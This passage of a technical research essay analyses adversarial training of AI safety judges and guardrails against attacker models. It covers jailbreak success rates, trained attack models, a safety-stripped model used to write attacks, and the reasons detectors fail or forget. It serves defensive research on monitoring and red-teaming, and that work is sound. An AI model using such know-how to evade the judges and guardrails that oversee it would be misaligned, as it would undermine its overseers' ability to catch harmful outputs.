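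The result is correct but modest. "Safe" means whatever the reward model scores as safe, and the theorem describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the second limit. They also add rewards that the proof does not cover, such as one for preserving the meaning of the original request, and argue that these constrain the players but leave the theorem intact.

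That argument has a gap. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, but one of the paper's constraints forbids refusing harmless requests. Repairing the proof would require a defender that meets the constraints and stays safe on every prompt while still answering the harmless ones. Safety training aims to produce such a defender, but whether a model can learn to be one is still an open question.

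Liu and colleagues also claim that fixing either player "nullifies the safety guarantee". The theorem does not support this. Suppose the adversary is fixed and sends each prompt *a* with some probability *q*(*a*) greater than zero. The defender's expected reward is

$$\sum_a q(a)\, r\bigl(a, \pi_D(a)\bigr)$$

where *π_D*(*a*) is its reply to *a*. The best defender chooses the best reply to each prompt separately. An unsafe reply earns −1 and a refusal at least 0, so it never replies unsafely. Under the same assumptions as the theorem, a fixed adversary is enough, as long as it gives every prompt some chance of appearing. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary does so in principle.

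A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10^50 will never appear during training, so the defender learns nothing about it. Training the adversary can make informative prompts common enough to appear. This is a good reason to adapt the adversary, but it concerns how quickly the defender learns, and updating the adversary's prompt instead of its weights could serve the same purpose. The claim does hold for an adversary that cannot produce certain prompts at all, because the defender's score then doesn't depend on how it answers them.

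Paulus and colleagues observe that in their idealised version of AdvGame, the defender's best reply to a given prompt does not depend on the adversary, because the defender is assumed to have access to the original request behind the prompt. A real defender receives only the rewritten version. If the same wording can hide either a harmful or a harmless request, the defender's best reply depends on how often the adversary uses it for each. The same problem applies to a judge whenever the wording alone does not determine the label.

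### Training only one side

Liu and colleagues also trained each side alone. Their *defender-only* run used a fixed set of prompts, and their *attacker-only* run trained an adversary against a fixed defender. In self-play, one model took both roles and trained on the results of each.

On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-14B 74.2% of the time. Defender-only training reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%. These runs included extra training on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness. Without it, the gap was larger, with attack success at 51.4% for defender-only training and 27.2% for self-play. On other tests there was sometimes little or no gap. On DAN, for example, attack success with the conversational training was 10.4% for defender-only training and 10.6% for self-play.

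The defender-only model scored almost perfectly on its own training prompts, so its training scores alone would have made it look stronger than the self-play model. An adversary that supplies new prompts makes this kind of overfitting harder. But the comparison does not show that the adversary has to be trained, because the two runs also used different data. The defender-only run used plain requests, while the adversary had rewritten half of the requests in self-play. Self-play also trained on 50% more examples. A frozen model could have rewritten the same requests, as AdvGame's fixed adversary did, but Liu and colleagues did not try this.

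Sharing weights may have its own disadvantages. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks under one prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. In their tests, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 41.1% of the time against Self-RedTeam's released Qwen2.5-7B model and 8.5% of the time against AdvGame's defender. However, Paulus and colleagues developed AdvGame, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

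The attacker-only run produced a narrow range of attacks. When GPT-4o classified them by 35 known tactics, 86.3% fell under a single tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% under self-play. Many of the attacker-only attacks were variations on a request for a disinformation campaign, even when the original request concerned something else, and only about 60% preserved the original request's intent.

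A plausible explanation is that an exploit keeps working against a defender that never learns, so the adversary can keep succeeding without finding another. Under self-play, the defender learns to block the exploit, and the adversary then needs a new one. If this is right, fine-tuning the judge should also make a frozen adversary's attacks more varied, at least when the operators remove old successful attacks from its prompt.

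### Narrowing during co-training

Tava's results complicate this explanation, because the adversary narrowed even though the defender was training too. Each of three runs alternated two adversary updates with one defender update. The adversary learned through GRPO, with a reward only for success. After every update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests outside its training data.

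Tava's measure of variety is Attack Diversity Retention, or ADR. A separate model turns each attack into a vector. Let *d_b*(*u*) be the average cosine distance between pairs of attacks for request *b* after *u* updates. Then

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

An ADR of 1 means the adversary has kept all its original variety. In the first run, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143, which gives an ADR of about 0.64.

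| After 24 adversary updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ADR among attacks of similar length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Success on the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success on the first attempt, after training | 73% | 58% | 81% |

The adversaries lost almost 40% of their variety while becoming far more successful. Part of the apparent loss arises because the attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar vectors. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was around 30%. Success was measured against the original defender, so these figures do not measure how well the adversaries did against the trained one.

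In two of the runs, ADR rose before it fell, peaking at 1.41 and 1.66 after the first and second updates, respectively. A project that stopped after two updates could have concluded from either run that training increased variety. In every run, ADR stayed at or above 0.75 until at least the tenth update. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical case also became more common, rising from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Their share at the end of training differed between runs, at 79% in the first and 32% in the third.

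Tava stopped after seeing results from the twenty-second update, which makes the confidence intervals somewhat optimistic. But the decline appeared in all three runs and in the much larger set of attacks written during training, so the stopping decision is unlikely to have caused it.

Liu and colleagues report that self-play kept attacks diverse, which seems to contradict Tava, but the two used different baselines. Liu and colleagues mainly compared self-play with training an adversary against a fixed defender, whereas Tava compared a trained adversary with the same model before training. Co-training could easily reduce variety, but by less than training against a fixed defender does. Tava had no run with a fixed defender, so the experiment can't test this directly. The measures also differ. Much of the evidence from Self-RedTeam concerns attacks on different requests, while ADR compares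 attacks on the same request.

How fast the defender learns may also matter. In Self-RedTeam, the adversary became less successful as the defender improved. In Tava's runs, the adversary's success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the early updates to 40% in the last few, apparently because the defender was too slow to close the exploits. This suggests that an operator should worry about narrowing when the fooling rate stays high or rises, even if the judge is being trained.

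Freezing the weights does not prevent narrowing either, as GPT-3.5's repetitive requests showed, but it makes narrowing easier to reverse. Deleting the examples from a frozen adversary's prompt restores its original range at once, while reversing narrowing in a trained adversary means restoring an earlier version and losing what it learned since. None of these four papers computes ADR for a frozen adversary, though it would be easy to do by comparing its attacks under the current prompt with its attacks under the first one.

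### What the extra training costs

DuoGuard gives the clearest breakdown of the time each round takes. One round took about 48 hours to generate text, 16 hours to train the adversary and 10 hours to train the judge. Freezing the adversary would have saved only 16 of the 74 hours, or 22%, because a frozen adversary still has to generate text.

Self-RedTeam's self-play took 44–48% longer than defender-only training, mainly because the model had to write new prompts. With conversational training added, the difference disappeared on Llama and was about 15% on Qwen2.5-7B. These figures include the time spent generating prompts, so they overstate how much time freezing the adversary's weights would save.

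The number of labels needed may be a more serious obstacle. Tava's adversary wrote 36,864 attacks in each run, and an automatic classifier decided which ones had succeeded. The adversary learned nothing from many of them, because GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same request. Early in the first run, the attempts in most groups of 16 either all failed or all succeeded. By comparison, O'Neill and colleagues' annotators labelled 250 usable requests in their entire experiment. A project that relies on people to label its texts can collect enough labels for prompt updates, but could hardly collect enough to train an adversary this way.

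Training the adversary doesn't avoid the problem of refusals either. DuoGuard used an uncensored model from the start. Paulus and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks, so they used a version with the safety training removed.

Training the adversary's weights also produces a capable attack model. AdvGame's adversary, given ten attempts per request, succeeded against the original Qwen model 55.6% of the time. Paulus and colleagues see this attack model as a benefit because developers can use it to test other systems, but they recommend keeping it in controlled settings.

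None of the four papers compares prompt updates with weight updates under equal budgets. AdvGame comes closest by comparing its trained adversary with PAIR and TAP, which adapt through their prompts. Against the original Qwen model, the trained adversary scored 55.6%, compared with 45.0% for PAIR and 48.8% for TAP. Against the original Llama model, it scored only 34.4%, compared with 42.5% for PAIR and 49.0% for TAP. However, the adversary had been trained for up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, while PAIR and TAP had to start a new search for each request. A fair test would give a prompted and a trained copy of the same model the same computing time and number of labels, train a separate judge against each, and then attack both judges with methods neither had seen.

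## When repeated retraining settles, cycles or forgets

If operators keep alternating between prompt updates and fine-tuning, the judge might stop changing, cycle between a few states, or learn each new attack while forgetting the last. The theorems behind DuoGuard and Self-RedTeam don't show which will happen. DuoGuard's covers only an adversary that barely changes, and Self-RedTeam's describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches it. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger safety guarantee for a trained attacker and defender, but it too applies only at an equilibrium, which their alternating updates approximate.

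In all these loops, the judge's next training data depend on how the current judge behaves. Learning theorists have studied this situation directly.

### A model that changes its own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey of the same name, trace concern about this effect to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published forecast changes the economy it describes.

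The theory of Perdomo and colleagues closely fits a prompted adversary, but they wrote about banks and their customers, so this application is an interpretation and not one of their results. Let *θ* stand for the judge's weights. The *distribution map* *D* maps each *θ* to the distribution of labelled texts that the adversary would produce after updating its prompt against that judge. On the classified-ads site, *D* covers everything between one fine-tuning run and the next, including how successes are chosen for the prompt, what the frozen model writes and how the moderator labels it. Nobody could write this function down, but the operators sample from it each time they run a round.

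The theory assumes that the data distribution depends only on the current judge. A frozen adversary comes closer to meeting this assumption than a trained one, because a trained adversary's outputs also depend on how earlier rounds changed its weights.

*Repeated risk minimisation* is the formal name for retraining on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

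Here *z* is a labelled text and *ℓ* is the loss. The new judge is the one with the lowest average loss on the texts that the previous judge provoked. A *stable point* is a judge that this procedure leaves unchanged:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta^{*})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple check for stability, in which one collects data under the current model, trains a new model on them, and sees whether the new model does better on those data. If it doesn't, the current model is stable. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never provide evidence against it. A different judge might still have a lower loss on the texts the language model would write in response to that judge.

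### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable point if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* measures how strongly the data distribution shifts when the model's parameters change, *γ* is the strong convexity of the loss, and *β* is its smoothness.

- The *sensitivity* *ε* limits how strongly the adversary reacts. If two judges are a distance *d* apart, the texts they provoke differ by at most *εd*. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one would have to shift the texts to turn one distribution into the other.
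- *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss. A loss with *γ* above zero is *strongly convex*, which means that it has the shape of a bowl with no flat directions.
- *β* limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when a text or the weights change.

The argument follows a change in the judge once around the loop. Take two judges a distance *d* apart. The texts they provoke differ by at most *εd*, so the average gradients on the two sets of texts differ by at most *βεd*. Now take the judge that minimises the loss on the first set. Its gradient there is zero, so its gradient on the second set is at most *βεd*. When the curvature is at least *γ*, a point whose gradient has size *g* lies within *g*/*γ* of the minimum. Retraining therefore produces two new judges that are at most

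$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\, d$$

apart. If *εβ*/*γ* is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance between any two judges. A standard theorem then guarantees exactly one stable point. Retraining leaves the stable point where it is and brings every other judge at least twice as close to it, so ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of about a thousand.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under similar assumptions, every stable point is close to the best possible judge, and closer when *ε* is small. So when the adversary reacts weakly, retraining converges to a nearly optimal judge.

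### A judge with one number

Suppose a judge is a single number *θ*, its estimate of how chatty illicit offers are, with negative values for curt ones. After each round the engineers set *θ* to the average chattiness of the adversary's posts, which minimises the average squared loss (*z* − *θ*)², where *z* is a post's chattiness. Suppose also that this average chattiness is 1 + *kθ*, where *θ* is the value used during that round. A negative *k* means the adversary writes more curtly the more the judge associates offers with chattiness.

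For this loss, *β* and *γ* are both 2, and *ε* is the absolute value of *k*, so by the theorem retraining converges when *k* lies between −1 and 1. The stable point is 1/(1 − *k*), and each round multiplies the distance to it by *k*.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Stable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***k* = −0.5, latest posts only** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
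| ***k* = −1.2, latest posts only** | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.488 | 0.455 |
| ***k* = −1.2, all posts so far** | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.448 | 0.455 |

In the first row, the judge overshoots by less each time and settles. In the second row, a stable point exists, but each round moves the judge 20% further from it. With *k* = −1, the judge would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

The adversary in the third row reacts as strongly as in the second, but the judge still settles. After two rounds, the engineers average 1 and −0.2 to get 0.4. The adversary responds with 0.52, and the average of 1, −0.2 and 0.52 is 0.44. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so the judge changes less each round.

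In this example, training on all past posts eventually brings the judge to the stable point for every *k* below 1, but the judge may first move much further away. With *k* = −10, it is 252 times as far from the stable point after five rounds as it was at the start, and only then starts to come back.

The judges in O'Neill and colleagues' design and in DuoGuard both keep training on old examples, while AdStyle's apparently trains only on the original articles and the newest rewrites.

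### Flat losses and adversaries with memory

The theorem does not cover a fine-tuned network. Many different settings of the network's weights produce the same verdicts, so its loss has flat directions and is not strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues give a small example in which retraining never settles because the loss is not strongly convex. Let *θ* lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be *βyθ*, and let the data respond with *y* = *εθ*. If *θ* is positive, so is *y*, and the loss is lowest at *θ* = −1. That makes *y* negative, and the loss is then lowest at *θ* = 1. The judge keeps jumping between −1 and 1, however weakly the data respond. Real fine-tuning starts from the current weights and takes a limited number of small steps, which probably prevents such jumps, though this is not proven.

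An adversary that keeps old successes in its prompt breaks a different assumption, because its texts no longer depend on the current judge alone. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each new distribution depend on the previous one as well. Their condition for convergence is stricter:

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1$$

When *β* equals *γ*, the limit on *ε* drops from 1 to ½. Brown and colleagues give an example in which retraining diverges when *ε* is between these limits. The adversary's average is 1 + *εθ* plus a memory term, which is *ε* times its own previous average. With *ε* = 0.6 and no memory term, a judge that starts at 1 moves to 1.6, then 1.96, and eventually settles at 2.5. With the memory term, the judge moves to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keeps growing.

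Both terms push in the same direction in that example. When the adversary moves *away* from the judge, memory can stabilize the loop instead. If *k* is again −1.2, and half of each batch repeats the previous batch while the other half responds to the current judge, the judge's next value is 0.5 − 0.1*θ*. Starting from 0, it moves to 0.5, then 0.45, and settles near 0.455. Brown and colleagues also consider this kind of batch. The result gives some support to replacing only part of the adversary's prompt in each round.

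Brown and colleagues also study a population divided into groups, each responding to the classifier from a different earlier round. Retraining still converges under the original condition, *ε* < *γ*/*β*, but more slowly. A prompt with equal numbers of successes from each of the last five rounds would roughly match this setup. The result doesn't cover O'Neill and colleagues' loop, because the list there grew without limit.

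One alternative is to retrain the classifier only after every group has adapted to it. In a simulation with loan applicants, this needed fewer retraining runs when the applicants responded weakly or moderately, but it took more rounds overall. In a frozen-adversary loop, it would mean several prompt updates between fine-tuning runs. That makes sense if fine-tuning is the main expense, but not if people have to label every batch.

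### How a judge forgets

A judge can also cycle because it forgets what it has learned. Suppose the adversary on the classified-ads site has two ways to disguise an offer of pills, as a house-clearance ad or as a lost-property notice. Each round, the engineers fine-tune the judge only on the latest posts, for long enough to overwrite what it learned before.

In round 1 the adversary writes house-clearance texts, and the judge learns to catch them. Because these texts no longer fool the judge, the prompt update leads the adversary to write lost-property notices instead. The judge trains on the notices and forgets how to catch the house-clearance texts, which work again in round 3.

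| | Judge after round 1 | Judge after round 2 | Judge after round 3 | Judge after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversary using clearances** | caught | passes | caught | passes |
| **Adversary using notices** | passes | caught | passes | caught |

The cross-play matrix shows that the fourth judge is no better than the second. The results within each round don't show this, because every attack succeeds at first and fails after training, as it would if both sides were improving. If the engineers had trained on the posts from both rounds, the cycle would have ended there, because the adversary has only two disguises.

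Fine-tuning rarely erases an old skill so completely, but developers still guard against forgetting. AgentPolicyForge mixes saved cases into each round. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) keeps every earlier detector and every earlier batch of simulated propaganda accounts, and samples from these at random during training so that each side can still counter strategies the other has dropped.

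### Mixtures of judges

Some cycles persist because no judge would stay the same after retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which all the data equal 1 when the judge's parameter *θ* is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining on the latest data moves *θ* back and forth between 0 and 1. Similar jumps in the data are plausible in a prompted loop, because a post enters the adversary's prompt as a success if the judge scores it at 0.49 but not at 0.51. A slight change in the judge can therefore replace much of the list of successes.

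Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by looking for a stable mixture of models. The operators save several models and pick one at random each time. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss than the mixture on the data that results from using the mixture.

Their main result concerns *regret*, the difference between the total loss over *T* rounds and the loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight:

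$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta)$$

A training method is *no-regret* if Regret*_T*/*T* shrinks towards zero for any sequence of data. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of the models produced by any such method is stable to within Regret*_T*/*T*. The proof is short because regret and stability have almost the same definition. Regret*_T*/*T* is the amount by which the best replacement would have beaten the mixture on the texts that appeared. Stability uses expected losses, and the difference between actual and expected losses averages out to zero. The proof makes no assumptions about the adversary, whose behaviour can change abruptly, and a version of it covers an adversary with unlimited memory.

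For a strongly convex loss, training on all past data is a no-regret method, and the gap shrinks roughly as (log *T*)/*T*. In the jumping example, this method gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching ½. Training on only the latest data can have high regret. In the game with two disguises, every new attack gets past the current judge, although a single judge that detected both disguises would have caught them all.

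The older theorem required the adversary to react weakly, whereas the new one requires a no-regret training method, which the operators can partly control. But nobody has shown that fine-tuning a language model is no-regret, since the standard proofs need a convex loss or something close to it.

A stable mixture may also be a poor defence. The judge in the jumping example gives the same noncommittal answer, near ½, to everything. That is the best available there, but Farina and Perdomo point to other cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss. In the game with two disguises, an equal mixture of the two forgetful judges would pass half of all offers, while a judge trained on both disguises would pass none. The guarantee also assumes that the data respond to whichever model is in use, so it does not cover someone who can resubmit a post until a lenient version of the model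 comes up.

Mixtures have a computational advantage. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that once *εβ*/*γ* exceeds 1, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

### What retraining converges to

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what a model has learned when retraining settles. Hardt splits the average outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model, called the *stable signal*, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. For example, the time people spend watching a video depends on its quality and on how prominently the platform displays it, and the platform bases that prominence on predicted watch time.

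For squared loss, this gives the same recursion as the one-number judge, with 1 as the stable signal and *k* as the strength of the feedback. Hardt shows that a penalty *λθ*² on large predictions divides every update by 1 + *λ*, so retraining converges whenever the size of *k* is below 1 + *λ*. With *k* = −1.2 and *λ* = 0.5, the judge's value goes from 0 to 0.667, 0.133 and 0.56, and eventually settles at 0.370. The penalty moves the stable point from 0.455 to 0.370, but the operators can calculate the factor and undo the shift.

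They may not need to wait for it to settle. Without the penalty, the first two changes in the diverging sequence 0, 1, −0.2 are 1 and −1.2. Their ratio is *k*, which gives the stable point, 1/2.2, after two rounds. This shortcut works only if the response is linear and has little noise, and a language model's response to a new prompt is unlikely to meet both conditions.

A different part of Hardt's analysis applies more directly. If the moderator labels posts without seeing the judge's verdicts, a post's label doesn't depend on the judge, so the feedback term is zero. The adversary changes only which posts appear. Hardt proves that this doesn't change the best prediction for any post, provided that the same posts remain possible and the model can give each post its own prediction. With unlimited data, such a judge would settle in one round and agree with the moderator, even where the moderator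 is wrong.

Real judges fall short of both conditions, and each failure above corresponds to one of them. The one-number judge can't treat different posts differently. The forgetful judge can, but old disguises disappear from its data as soon as they stop working. A more capable judge addresses the first problem and a store of old examples addresses the second, and neither requires slowing the adversary down.

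### Evidence from many rounds

Most experiments with prompted adversaries stop after five or ten rounds. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports 20 rounds with people as the adversaries. They tried to fool a model that decides whether one text follows from another, and the researchers retrained it between rounds. Models trained on the resulting examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on examples people had written without trying to fool a model. The adversarial examples were also more varied. This is good evidence that attacking a repeatedly retrained model can keep producing useful data for many rounds, but people can invent attacks that no prompt would elicit from a given language model.

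*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent record of a prompted contest. Its judge is a guardrail that approves or rejects an agent's actions and explains each rejection in a message that the attacker can also read. The attacker and guardrail each keep a library of written "skills", and a language model revises both libraries after studying what worked. Neither side's weights change, so *FORK* belongs with Do and colleagues' prompt-only game and provides only indirect evidence about fine-tuned judges.

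Man and colleagues ran four attacker updates and four guardrail updates on 65 training scenarios, then tested every saved attacker against every saved guardrail. Averaged over the attackers, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first guardrail update and to 32.7% after the second, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The agent still completed between 81.5% and 85.6% of legitimate tasks when no attacker was present, so the guardrail had not simply started to reject everything.

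Each later attacker update raised success against the current guardrail only slightly, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points, or one, three and one additional scenarios. The third guardrail was most vulnerable to the second attacker, not the third or fourth. This may be mild forgetting, though a few scenarios could account for the difference. O'Neill and colleagues' fooling matrix did not clearly show whether the adversary had improved at all.

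Man and colleagues deployed the guardrail from the second update. They also trained variants and compared them on 474 new scenarios, with an attacker that adapted to every message:

| Guardrail | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rejection message, no learned skills | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations, no learned skills | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Skills learned against the first attacker only | 35.8% | 64.2% |
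| Skills learned against the latest attacker | 36.2% | 67.5% |
| Skills learned against a mixture of attackers | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The last version uses the cross-play results to choose opponents. The program finds the mixture of saved attackers that does best against whichever mixture of guardrails resists it most, then trains the guardrail mostly against that mixture of attackers. In the game with two disguises, it would pick each disguise half the time, so the guardrail would have to remember both.

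Training the guardrail against only the latest version of an evolving attacker did not improve security: 36.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 35.8% for an attacker that never evolved. Security improved only when older attackers stayed in the mixture, as the theory would suggest. However, each row comes from a single training run, and five points on 474 scenarios is not a large margin. The untrained guardrail in the first row, which revealed nothing, was about as secure as the best one, although the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks under its supervision.

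### Why a fooling rate falls

A plateau like FORK's, or a steady fall in the fooling rate, can have several causes. The judge may have become robust. The adversary may have run out of attacks it can write. Or the adversary's prompt may be full of tricks the judge has already trained on, while the same model could still find new ones with a different prompt. In all three cases retraining changes little, so a judge can pass the stability check because the adversary is weak.

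Tian and Rizoiu's experiments show that success against one opponent can be misleading. Their detectors look for accounts that belong to state-run propaganda campaigns on Twitter. The opponents are simulated accounts that learn when to post, with what emotion, and whether to write or retweet, while a frozen language model only writes the text. Unlike the adversary in the frozen design, these accounts adapt by changing weights. Some start as imitations of real campaigns, some have first learned to attract engagement, and some have first learned to evade a fixed detector. The table gives F1 scores, where guessing would score about 0.5.

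| Detector trained on | Imitators | Engagement seekers | Evaders | Real campaigns by unseen actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Imitators that adapt to it | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Accounts from all ten simulated contests | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The detector in the second row gained 0.28 against its own opponents but almost nothing against others, a nearly pure case of co-adaptation. The third detector's gains carried over to real campaigns. Tian and Rizoiu also froze this detector and trained new evasive accounts against it. These escaped detection 18–23% of the time, compared with 15% for the accounts in the main test, so the detector did somewhat worse against new opponents but still caught most of them.

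The operators of a frozen adversary can run similar tests with little effort. Suppose the share of real offers that get past the judge falls from 40% to 10% over several rounds. The operators then stop fine-tuning the judge and try four things.

1. They empty the adversary's prompt and let the same model start again, with several prompt updates against the current judge.
2. They do the same with a language model from another developer.
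3. They bring back the saved prompts from earlier rounds and have the adversary write new posts with them. Reusing the old posts would mostly test whether the judge remembers its training data.
4. They run the judge on real posts from the site, with labels from people who took no part in the loop.

The first two tests need fresh adversaries because a prompt that grew up alongside the judge carries the history of that contest. Each likely cause should leave a different pattern:

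| Cause of the fall | Same model, new prompt | Different model | Old prompts | Real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robust judge** | few offers pass | few pass | few pass | fewer errors |
| **Stale prompt** | many pass | many probably pass | few pass | little change |
| **Exhausted adversary** | few pass | many pass | few pass | little change |
| **Judge that forgets** | many may pass | many may pass | many pass | possibly more errors |
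| **Judge that flags too much** | few pass | few pass | few pass | more wrongful blocks |

These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it, because causes can overlap and a robust judge can perform well on real posts from the start. A stale prompt is the easiest to fix, because the operators can keep using the new prompt. If the adversary has run out of new attacks, more rounds with the same model will add little, so the operators need a different model or one with trainable weights.

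The fresh adversaries must have a fair chance to adapt, because a single batch from an empty prompt would show only that the judge can handle the model's first attempts. The batches must also be large enough. If none of 30 real offers gets past the judge, the true pass rate could still be almost 10%.

Real posts are the best evidence about wrongful blocks, and the adversary has not influenced them. But most come from people who were not trying very hard to evade the judge, so a judge can do well on real posts and still fail against someone who tries hard.
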